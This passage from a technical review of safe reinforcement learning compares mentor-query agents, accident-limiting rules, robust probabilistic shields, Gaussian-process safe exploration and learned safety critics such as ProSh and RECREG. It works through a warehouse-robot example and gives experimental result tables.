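Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000, it can only guess, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. At an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong choice, the expected number of catastrophes is more than 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000.

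Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid this result with two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. A safe action that changes at random in ever more sections violates this condition. The second is local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's choice in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for an earlier, similar situation where the mentor chose that action. If there isn't one, it asks for help. Learning keeps wrong predictions rare, and the similarity requirement limits the harm each one can do. If the earlier situation was 0.01 away, for example, a mistake adds at most 0.01L to the probability of catastrophe. As T grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help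 go to zero. The mentor's own risk remains, so the agent can still act recklessly if its mentor does.

Plaut and colleagues extend this to tasks where the agent must also earn reward and can never start again. Regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would require questions on about 3% of steps with one dimension and 53% with ten. Getting down to 1% with ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps.

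Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples to start with. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is still an unsolved problem. They describe the agent as having no prior knowledge of its environment, but it still needs the class of possible mentor policies and a way to measure similarity.

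*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a different rule for when the agent should ask its mentor for help. The agent assigns some probability to every conceivable environment, so it can never rule out that an event it has not yet seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. When this possibility lowers the expected value of its plans below a threshold, the mentor takes over. The agent hands over control for safety reasons only a constant number of times. The result applies to an idealised agent, since no real computer can consider every conceivable environment.

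### Learning from accidents

An agent with no model, fallback or mentor can only accept some accidents and limit their number. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a simple rule in which the agent tries actions at random and permanently drops any action that causes damage. An action that causes damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average, so the warehouse robot would take about 200 fast steps, fall on the last one and never take another. The number of accidents cannot exceed the number of unsafe actions, and the agent never drops a perfectly safe action.

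The agent finds every unsafe action after a finite number of tries on average, but it cannot tell when it has finished. An action that has worked 1,000 times could be harmless or have a one-in-a-million risk. The agent can know when to stop only if someone supplies the smallest risk that an unsafe action could have. For ten actions, two of them unsafe with a risk of at least 0.005, Castellano and colleagues' bound on the average number of tries is about 2,160. If the smallest possible risk is one in a million, the bound rises to almost 11 million.

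If a small risk is acceptable, one accident is no longer enough evidence to reject an action, so the agent needs a statistical test. Suppose it should reject actions with an accident risk above 1% per try and keep those at or below 0.5%, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting an action it should keep. Rejecting a bad action can take about 1,540 tries on average. If the action's risk is just above 1%, that means about 15 accidents.

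Castellano and colleagues also consider actions whose damage appears several steps later, and again prove that the agent finds all the unsafe ones in finite expected time. Their proof assumes the agent can try any action from any state on demand. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot that has fallen down the stairs can't go back to the top on demand to try another action.

### How far the theorems describe real tasks

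The impossibility theorems are about the worst case, and most real tasks are easier. For example, stairwells look different from storerooms, and the people who build warehouse robots know that falling is dangerous. The theorems mean that any guarantee better than the worst case must use information like this, not that every new robot has a 50% chance of disaster.

Simulators and resets change the problem more fundamentally because they make mistakes recoverable. A simulated robot can open both doors, fall and start again, so the high violation rates of learned constraint methods during training are usually harmless. Plaut and colleagues accept that training in a controlled setting avoids the problem, but argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once deployed. A robot that has practised on simulated stairs may still have to make the same blind guess at a loading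 dock that the simulator left out.

Some mistakes that an agent cannot undo can be fixed by a person. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) consider robots that learn without automatic resets and can get stuck, for example when an arm pushes an object off the table and cannot retrieve it. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states and asks for help if the robot enters one. In tests on continuous-control tasks, it needed less data and fewer human interventions than existing methods. Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, this robot can ask for help after the mistake, which works for a dropped object but not for an injured person. A warehouse with spare robots could also treat a robot's fall as recoverable, provided nobody was hurt.

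Real dangers also often come with warning signs. Plaut and colleagues note that someone who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food, and that their model does not capture this kind of learning. A robot's wheels may slip several times before it falls, and each slip is evidence about the floor. But to use that evidence before its first fall, the robot has to know that slipping signals danger, or have a mentor who can tell it.

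## How much data can stand in for a known model?

A warehouse robot can estimate how often a fast step ends in a fall by taking fast steps and counting the falls. With enough data, a shield built from these counts can allow nearly as many actions as one built from the true probability. But the amount required is often very large, and counting cannot supply everything a shield needs.

### From counts to intervals

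The simplest method treats the observed rate as the true one. But a robot with a true risk of 0.5% per fast step has about a one-in-four chance of falling three times or fewer in 1,000 tries. If it fell three times, a shield using this method would put the risk at 0.3% and allow 17 fast steps per trip. The robot would then fall on 8.2% of trips, over the 5% limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by putting an interval around each probability and planning for the worst value inside it. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If an outcome occurred k times in N tries, the interval runs from

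Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1) to Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k).

Beta⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, and τ is the highest acceptable chance that the interval misses the true value. With τ = 0.05 and five falls in 1,000 steps, the upper end of the interval is 1.16%. A robot with a 1.16% risk of falling at each step would fall five times or fewer in only 2.5% of 1,000-step trials.

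*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2N) on either side of the estimated rate. The table shows what each formula would allow the warehouse robot if its observed fall rate exactly matched the true rate.

| Fast steps tried | Falls | Clopper–Pearson upper bound | Fast steps allowed per trip | Hoeffding upper bound | Fast steps allowed with Hoeffding |
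| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.16% | 4 | 4.79% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.66% | 7 | 1.86% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.55% | 9 | 0.93% | 5 |

With the true probability, the shield would allow ten. Hoeffding's margin is the same for rare and common outcomes, so it is wider than necessary for rare accidents. Galesloot and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals are possible. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, call the statistics in leading tools of this kind "quite naive", and the table suggests that the choice of statistical method matters a great deal.

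Unless the data come from a simulator or old logs, collecting them means real falls. Going from seven fast steps to nine takes 450 more falls, as many as the robot would have in 9,000 trips at the 5% limit. Reaching ten would take nearly 1.5 million tries and more than 7,000 falls. The risk with ten fast steps is only just under the limit, so confirming it requires a very narrow interval, and halving the interval's width takes about four times as many tries.

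A realistic model has many unknown probabilities, and one wrong interval can invalidate the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable error among all the transitions. Suppose the risk of a fast step may differ at each of the robot's 20 positions. Each fast step has two outcomes, so there are 40 intervals, and an overall confidence of 95% allows each interval an error of 0.00125. With 50 falls in 10,000 tries at every position, the stricter intervals reduce the number of fast steps the shield allows only from seven to six, but the robot now needs 200,000 tries and falls 1,000 times.

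### Planning for the worst case

A model with a set of possible probabilities for each action is called a robust Markov decision process. It works like a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the most harmful probabilities that fit the intervals. For each state s, the shield needs an upper bound β(s) on the probability of a breach when the agent acts as safely as it can. The bound is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it can be computed by repeatedly applying

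β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′).

The calculation is the same as for known probabilities, except that it takes the maximum over every P that fits the intervals. If β in the starting state is above the limit, the data are insufficient to build a shield.

The shield also tracks a budget, which is the probability of a breach that the agent may still incur. An action is acceptable if the worst-case average budget after it is no higher than the current budget, counting a fall as 100%. For a robot whose chance of falling on each fast step is at most 1.16%, the budget starts at 5% and drops to 3.9%, 2.8%, 1.6% and 0.4% over four fast steps. The remaining budget is too small to allow a fifth fast step every time, but the robot could choose at random and take one on about 39% of trips. Because the budget limits total risk, it fixes a flaw in shields that judge each step separately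 and so approve 20 small risks in a row.

If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield allows is safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that for any policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals, the shield allows a policy that earns almost as much reward.

This is consistent with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can enforce a total risk limit without sometimes interfering with a safe policy, because the agent here also chooses how to divide its budget among the possible next states. Before the dispatcher picks a stairwell, the robot could assign 9.6% to the east and 0.4% to the west, which averages 5%, and then hurry the whole way if sent east. The split gives the shield information about what the robot would have done in the other stairwell.

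The version in the experiments is more restrictive because it adds the same spare amount to every next state. The robot would get 5% at each stairwell and could not hurry the whole way at either. This keeps the safety guarantee but reduces the reward.

### What the experiments found

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three simulated environments, each in two versions. In the first, an agent manages the buffer of a media stream. In the second, it crosses a 15×15 grid that contains bombs, and it slips on 10% of its moves. In the third, it plays Pac-Man, collecting coins and avoiding a ghost. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, which leaves 4,624 states. Including them would multiply that number by up to 268 million.

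The team sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times and set the overall confidence to 95%. Shields that used the observed rates directly often earned high rewards, but they frequently violated the safety threshold with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the threshold but were overcautious with little data. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the exact probabilities.

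With too few samples, the team sometimes could not build a robust shield, for example in the version of Pac-Man where the agent slips. The warehouse robot would have the same problem without prior knowledge that slow steps are safe. After 1,000 slow steps without a fall, the upper bound on the risk of a fall would be 0.37% per slow step, or 7.1% for a trip of 20. Even the most careful plan would then appear to break the 5% limit.

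The case that the robust shields meet strict limits rests mainly on the proof, because the tests are weak evidence. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the team averaged over three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the true breach rate could be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence, and the stricter version of Pac-Man allows only 5%. Four of the six tasks required only half of the episodes to be safe.

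The experiments also relied on a simulator that could start from any state. Sampling a single action 20,000 times in each of the 4,624 Pac-Man states takes over 92 million samples, more than any physical robot could collect. The intervals account for sampling error, but not for differences between the simulator and the real world.

### Outcomes that never appear in the data

Counting events cannot prove that an event is impossible. After N slow steps without a fall, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of a fall per slow step is about 3.7/N, which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. With enough steps, the bound becomes small enough for a 20-step trip, but no positive bound is small enough if the robot must never fall, however long it works.

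One remedy is to supply the graph of the model, which specifies the outcomes that can follow each action. An engineer who knows that a slow step cannot end in a fall can rule out that outcome without any data.

The alternative is to supply a minimum probability p_min that every possible outcome must have. The chance of missing such an outcome in N tries is at most (1 − p_min)^N. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) therefore requires at least

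N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tries, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.001, this is 2,995 tries, and with a p_min of one in a million, it is about 3 million. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar test. If the lower bounds for all the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another one.

Someone has to choose p_min by judgement, as with the smallest possible risk in the work of Castellano and colleagues. If an engineer sets it to 0.001 but a slow step causes a fall once in 5,000 tries, the shield can wrongly treat slow steps as harmless.

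An unknown graph also requires many more intervals, because any state might lead to any other. The 4,624 Pac-Man states have 21 million possible transitions for each action. Dividing an error probability of 0.05 among them makes each Hoeffding interval only about 2.4 times as wide as a single 95% interval. Not knowing which transitions are possible is a bigger obstacle than the extra intervals.

### Collecting the data safely

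Building the shield only after gathering data leaves the agent unprotected in the meantime. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes starting from a known graph and rebuilding the shield repeatedly as the agent learns. The agent does not need a simulator that can jump to any state.

A cautious shield can block the actions that would provide the data to make it less cautious. Before the warehouse robot has tried any fast steps, their risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A robust shield that judges actions one at a time uses the upper end of each risk interval, so it blocks all fast steps and the robot never learns more about them. An optimistic shield uses the lower end. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

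With Clopper–Pearson intervals, an optimistic shield that tracked total risk would allow the warehouse robot 20 fast steps per trip after 1,000 tries, 13 after 10,000 and 11 after 100,000. The robot would collect data, but it would break the 5% limit at all three stages. The work of Liu and colleagues would permit a single fast step on a random 5% of trips, which is safer but slow, because 1,000 tries would take about 20,000 trips.

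Using old logs avoids further risk during data collection because another policy has already gathered the data. Galesloot and colleagues build a robust shield from a fixed dataset, given the graph and a list of unsafe states. Their learning algorithm keeps to the old policy where an action rarely appears in the data and looks for improvements elsewhere, while the shield blocks actions whose worst-case risk is too high. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. But logs from careful robots contain few fast steps, so they provide little evidence for allowing more of them.

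Neither the adaptive shield nor the one for logs keeps a budget, so neither limits the total risk of a trip.

### Growing a safe region in continuous systems

Counting outcomes works only if the same situation comes up many times. A robot arm is almost never in exactly the same position at the same speed twice, so it has to learn from similar situations. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that predicts an unknown function's value at any point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is small near earlier measurements and grows with distance, at a rate set by a formula called the kernel. If the kernel suits the function, the true value lies within μ ± βσ with high probability, where μ is the prediction, σ is the uncertainty and β depends on the desired confidence.

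*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) uses these bounds to expand a region known to be safe. In the earlier floor-grip example (minimum grip 0.5, L = 0.1 per metre), suppose the GP predicts a grip of 0.75 ± 0.15 at the edge of the safe region. The lower bound of 0.6 certifies the floor up to one metre beyond the edge. If more measurements narrow the range to ± 0.05, the lower bound rises to 0.7 and certifies two metres. The robot can then move outward, measure again and repeat.

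Earlier algorithms measured the whole border of the safe region, even parts irrelevant to the task. Turchetta and colleagues let an ordinary learning algorithm propose where to go, among the places that could still turn out to be safe. If a proposed place isn't certified as safe yet, the agent takes only the measurements that help decide whether it is. This needed far less data in their experiments.

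How far the region can grow depends on the system. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports a two-dimensional test in which the region grew by 27.7% over twelve iterations without a violation. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes and also starts from a given safe set.

The same idea can work with whole policies instead of places. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a GP to learn the dynamics and treats a policy as acceptable if its expected cost stays below the limit under every plausible version of the dynamics. The agent first runs the acceptable policies it can learn most from, which enlarges that set, and then looks for reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* merges these two stages by adding bonuses for exploration and expansion to the reward.

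On two small control tasks, As and colleagues recorded no safety cost during learning. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty incurred safety costs, although it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, they replaced the GP with a set of neural networks and let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before they began counting constraint violations. After that, the agent still broke the constraints, but much less than earlier methods did. The warm-up was less than 5% of all the data, but on a physical robot someone would have to supervise it.

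### Checking whether the backup can recover

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a learned model with a backup policy. Before each action, the shield uses the Gaussian process to predict the likely states at each step if the agent took that action once and the backup then took over for N steps. The agent may act if all these states are within the safe region and those at the last step lie inside a set that the backup can never leave. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

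The agent can therefore leave the backup's own safe set as long as the backup could bring it back. Each check allows a small probability of error, and these probabilities add up over time. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 98% probability of safety over 200 steps, but only 90% over 1,000. Establishing that tolerance with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 sampled futures per check, so the shield calculates the clouds with a formula instead.

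All these methods learn something from data, but each still needs a good deal of outside knowledge.

| Method | What the data supply | What someone must supply or assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Transition probabilities | A finite safety model, correct labels, and the graph or a minimum probability |
| Safe-region expansion (Turchetta and colleagues) | Which places are safe | A safe starting set, possible moves, a suitable kernel and a limit on how fast safety changes |
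| Safe-policy expansion (As and colleagues) | Dynamics | Safe starting policies, a cost function, a suitable kernel, smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise |
| Recovery-based shield (Goodall and Belardinelli) | Dynamics | A backup policy, a set it never leaves, a safe region, smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated GP, nearly Gaussian clouds, known sensor noise and bounded disturbances |

Some of these assumptions did not fully hold in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments. In one obstacle task, the predicted clouds failed a test for a Gaussian shape at 13 of 21 time steps, including the last nine. Goodall and Belardinelli consider most of the deviations negligible, and with 5,000 samples the test detects even small ones. The shielded agent also committed some violations early in training, before the GP was well calibrated. The agent had to learn the dynamics, but the backup policies came from the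 simulators' equations or a linear approximation of them, which an engineer would not have for an unknown system.

By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten tasks, while CPO still had violations in eight. However, the shielded agent sometimes earned much less reward. When the goal was to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, the shielded agent earned a reward of 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time.

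The hardest test was a simulated one-legged hopper with 11 state variables. The set of states in which its backup policy could keep it upright was tiny, and the evidence for that set was 256 simulated runs per candidate size, not a proof. The shield intervened at every step, so the hopper stayed upright and earned the full 1,000 points for doing so, but the learned policy never controlled it.

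## Can the shield itself be learned?

An agent can learn its own shield from experience, but the shield is then only as reliable as its estimates, which are worst in situations the agent has not met. The methods in the last section counted outcomes or assumed smooth dynamics. Neither suits a robot that relies on camera images and almost never sees the same one twice. Neural networks can handle such inputs. They can learn either a safety critic, which directly estimates how likely an action is to lead to a breach, or a world model, which predicts what will happen next so that the shield can simulate possible futures before the agent acts.

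### Safety critics

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A critic Q estimates the risk of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, overrides included. It should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is itself a breach and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state and a′ is the agent's next action. With γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever breaching the constraint. Training repeatedly moves the estimate on the left towards the value on the right, using recorded steps. The override rule is then simple: if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, the agent executes the task policy's action, and otherwise it executes the recovery policy's.

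Suppose the warehouse robot's task policy always goes fast, its recovery policy always goes slowly, and ε is 5%. A perfectly accurate critic estimates a 0.5% risk for a fast step at the last of the 20 positions. One position earlier, the risk is about 1%, because another fast step will follow. With ten steps left it is 4.9%, and with eleven it is 5.4%, which exceeds ε. The robot therefore goes slowly for the first ten steps and fast for the last ten, and it falls on 4.9% of trips. Here, one threshold can limit the risk of the whole trip because the critic's estimate includes the risks the robot will take later.

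A critic trained on data without violations has no basis for predicting them. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, therefore trains its critic in advance on recorded violations, such as a small number of controlled collisions with a wall. These recordings don't have to show the task done well. Recovery RL traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best earlier method in six simulated domains, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

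Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead make the critic overestimate risk on purpose. Their training objective, which the critic minimises, is

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions) + ½ · (prediction error)².

The first part raises the estimated risk of actions the policy is likely to choose and lowers it for actions in the data. An action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. If the critic rejects an action, the agent draws another from its policy, up to 100 times, and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk if none passes.

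Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. The bound has the same large error term as the one for Constrained Policy Optimization, about 1,400 times ε with typical settings, but subtracts 100 times the critic's average overestimate. The critic would have to overestimate by an average of about 14 times ε to cancel the error term, so the bound is usually too loose to be useful. In five simulated domains, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning purely online, with only a failure signal, must fail a few times.

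### Simulating futures

A critic outputs a single number, which doesn't show what might go wrong. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduced latent shielding, in which the agent learns the abstraction that engineers would normally write for a shield. "Latent" refers to the compressed description that the networks use in place of raw images. The paper suggests that the abstraction may make the shield easier to explain than one without it.

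*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), or AMBS, also simulates futures in a latent world model and adds a network that predicts breaches. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extended the approach to continuous environments. The guarantees hold only if the model is accurate enough.

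That requirement gets harder to meet the further ahead the shield looks. Goodall and Belardinelli prove in *RECREG* that if each predicted step has an error of at most α, the error after t steps is at most αt. An error of 0.1 percentage points per step could grow to 3 points over 30 steps. A shield that blocks actions with more than a 1% risk would then be unreliable.

### ProSh and the cost of a critic's errors

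Most shields check one action at a time. ProSh, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in October 2025, instead adjusts the probabilities with which the agent chooses among actions. The agent has a budget of expected future cost, and a learned critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the expected cost of the agent's proposed probabilities exceeds the budget, the shield shifts some probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

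Suppose the warehouse robot can take only 2% more risk. Its proposed mixture of actions carries a 6% risk, and the safest action carries none. The shield chooses the safest action two thirds of the time, which lowers the average risk to 2%. A shield that could only accept or reject the whole proposal would reject it.

For a starting budget x₀, the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. This bound holds during training as well as afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200Δ. If the limit is a 5% chance of a fall, an error of 0.025 percentage points in a single state is enough to double the bound. A designer could compensate by starting with a smaller budget, but would need to know Δ, and measuring it requires the true costs that the critic is there to estimate. For small finite environments, Hamel-De le Court and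 colleagues cite a classical result on Q-learning, a standard way to learn such estimates, which implies that Δ shrinks to zero with enough exploration. Their own results on finding the best policy cover only deterministic environments.

In experiments on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each, ProSh stayed under the cost limit throughout training on the two tasks with speed limits. On the two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary, it stayed under the limit after a few steps. It was weaker on the two tasks where a robot had to reach goals among hazards, with average cost around or below the limit but a spread between runs that extended above it. On the goal task with the simpler of the two robots, ProSh also earned less reward than CPO. Another method was safer on the goal tasks but earned almost no reward.

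### RECREG: one algorithm, three levels of knowledge

RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli published in October 2026, also has a task policy and a learned backup policy, but it calculates risk differently from Recovery RL. Recovery RL assumes that the agent will carry on as usual after the proposed action, while RECREG assumes that the backup policy will take over from then on. If the warehouse robot currently hurries all the way, a fast step at the start has a 9.5% risk by Recovery RL's calculation and 0.5% by RECREG's. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL's calculation leads to unnecessary overrides.

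The risk calculation ignores later risks from the task policy, so a single threshold can't limit the risk over the whole trip. RECREG therefore sets a threshold ε_t for each step, and the thresholds must add up to no more than the overall limit ε. Under the first theorem, the probability of a breach is at most ε if the shield checks every action correctly and the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. This holds for any task policy, even one designed to cause an accident.

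The proof leaves out the risk from the backup policy itself. Suppose the route starts with a wet ramp where the robot has a 4% chance of falling at any speed. The shield rejects the task policy's action there and hands control to the backup, but the robot can still fall. The thresholds for the remaining 19 steps then allow almost another 5%, bringing the total to more than 8%. To keep the trip under its limit, the thresholds would have to add up to about 1%. This omission does not matter if the backup is almost perfectly safe from the start, as slow steps are in the original warehouse.

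As before, splitting the limit evenly across the trip would rule out every fast step. In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli start with the full budget and subtract only the immediate risk of each step. After surviving one fast step, the robot has 4.5% left, and it can take ten in all. This keeps the risk within the limit in the warehouse, but not always elsewhere. Suppose an action sends the robot into one of two aisles at random. In one, the risk of falling is 8% even with the backup, and in the other it is zero. The average is 4%, so the shield allows the action, and the budget stays at 5% because the action had no immediate risk. If the robot lands in the safe aisle, it can then use that whole budget on fast steps, so it can fall on about 6.5% of trips overall. Shields that divide the budget among the possible next states avoid this, but they give the agent a more complicated choice to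 learn.

As mentioned earlier, the guarantee applies from the first episode if the agent knows the transition probabilities, after enough visits if it estimates them, and only at convergence if it has no model. The three modes check actions differently:

- **Exact mode.** The agent computes the backup policy and the safe actions from the true probabilities before it starts.
- **Estimated mode.** The agent counts outcomes and uses the observed frequencies to calculate risk over the next H steps. Even after enough visits, the limit holds only with high probability.
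- **Model-free mode.** The agent learns one critic for each number of steps remaining, from H down to one, and each critic builds on the one below it. The proof sets no deadline by which the shield must become correct.

All three modes assume that the risk of a dangerous action becomes apparent within H steps. For example, a car that is too close to stop will soon crash, and a submarine that stays down will run out of oxygen.

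### How many visits are enough?

In the estimated mode, the number of visits required for each action in each state grows in proportion to

(H / ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S| / δ),

where ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the acceptable chance that the estimates are wrong. With a horizon of 10, a tolerance of 0.01, 100 states, five actions and δ = 0.01, this comes to roughly 10⁹ visits before constants. A more precise inequality inside the proof gives about 160 million. At ten actions per second, a robot would need six months to try one action in one state that often, and about 250 years to cover all 500 combinations.

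Even these figures understate the requirement, because the tolerance must be smaller than the threshold for each step. The experiments in small environments used a tolerance of 0.0005, which makes the requirement 400 times larger.

The theorem provides no safe way for the agent to collect these data. Taking 160 million fast steps at one point beside the stairwell would cause about 800,000 falls. A working shield makes the data harder to collect by blocking the visits that the theorem requires. In practice, a learner could stop trying an action once it was plainly too dangerous, but the theorem requires the same precision everywhere. A simulator would make the falls harmless, and Goodall and Belardinelli ran all their experiments in simulation.

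The same difficulty is greater in the model-free mode. Its proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes that the backup policy's risk estimates start at zero, so an untried action looks perfectly safe until an accident corrects the estimate.

### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on simulated tasks with up to 8,124 states. The table shows the percentage of safe episodes, followed by the average reward, over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

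| Task and safety target | Exact | Estimated | Model-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming, 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 98.5%, −22.9 | 96.1%, −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing, 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 99.8%, 1.00 | 99.8%, 1.00 |
| Large grid with a 22-state rule, 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 99.6%, 23.2 | 97.9%, 26.5 |
| Mini Pacman, 99% | 99.7%, 1.00 | 98.4%, 0.06 | 89.4%, 0.91 |

The exact mode missed its target only in media streaming, by about one standard error. On all four tasks, it earned more reward than an earlier shield that divides its budget among next states.

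The disadvantage of lacking a model is clearest in Mini Pacman, where the agent has to collect one piece of food without touching a ghost. In the estimated mode, the agent stayed fairly safe but almost never got the food. In the model-free mode, it usually got the food, but a ghost caught it in more than one episode in ten. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty did about as well, with 89.1% safe episodes and a reward of 0.98, so the learned shield had no advantage there.

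The estimated and model-free modes each missed the target on four of the nine combinations of task and rule. This count uses the 99% target that the results give for the large grid. The description of that environment gives 97.5% instead, and with that target the estimated mode missed three targets and the model-free mode missed only Mini Pacman. These figures are from the end of training, so they don't show how many accidents the agents had while their shields were still inaccurate.

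Checking actions with an estimated model was also slow. In Mini Pacman, the exact and model-free modes ran at about 2,600 steps per second. The estimated mode ran at 250 when it calculated risks exactly and 27 when it sampled possible futures.

### Results with camera images and video games

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a latent world model. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps. It estimates the risk of a breach from the share of futures that contain one, and calls the backup policy if the estimate exceeds 1%.

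In the video game Seaquest, the first rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The second required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. In Safety Gym, a robot had to reach goals without touching hazards. The table gives average reward, then violations per 10,000 steps, over five runs.

| Task | DreamerV3 without constraints | DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | AMBS | RECREG |
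| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest, first rule | 2,440; 5.3 | 706; 9.8 | 2,350; 4.2 | 3,140; 4.4 |
| Seaquest, second rule | 2,440; 17.9 | 580; 1.9 | 2,480; 2.0 | 2,700; 2.5 |
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 22.2; 562 | 19.1; 111 | 16.7; 38 | 17.3; 50 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 20.6; 1,880 | 12.7; 337 | 6.4; 126 | 7.9; 213 |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 17.4; 836 | 11.2; 444 | 7.3; 55 | 7.6; 37 |

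RECREG earned the highest reward in Seaquest, though its lead over AMBS on the second rule was well within the variation between runs. The first rule was easy to follow because it largely describes good play. In Safety Gym, RECREG and AMBS performed almost identically. Both broke the rules much less than the other two methods but also earned less reward.

The guarantee from the small environments does not carry over to these tests. The shield allowed a 1% risk at every step, which adds up to 1,000% over a 1,000-step episode, so the theorem sets no useful limit. On the second level of the point robot's task, RECREG had about 21 violations per 1,000 steps, which is above even the 1% allowed for a single step. One slow pass through a hazard can count as several violations, but the rule forbade any contact with a hazard.

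### When the shield and the policy share their data

A learned shield is least reliable where the agent has not been, which is also where the agent most needs it. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 100 fast steps in a new aisle without falling, which happens 61% of the time if the true risk is 0.5% per step. A critic trained on these steps can reasonably estimate the risk as zero, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data includes risks of up to 3.6%.

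Experience also corrects the critic's underestimates of risk more readily than its overestimates. If the critic underestimates a risk, the agent takes the action and eventually has an accident that raises the estimate. But the shield blocks actions whose risk is overestimated, so the agent collects no evidence that they were safe.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes the same conflict for world models. The agent must visit unsafe states to learn an accurate model, and it could avoid them completely only if it knew all the hazards in advance. It follows a plan from its world model only if the plan's first action has learned value estimates at least as good as those of the safe policy's action, for both reward and cost. This check can reject a plan that exploits an error in the world model, but the value estimates are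 learned from the same experience as the model, so they can miss the same hazard.

As the agent gets safer, new data contain fewer breaches, and the critic can get worse at recognising failures it once detected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) counters this by storing safe and unsafe experiences separately and training on both throughout. This keeps old failures in the training data, but it can't supply examples of failures the agent has never had. The method also uses a conservative estimate of the probability of staying safe.

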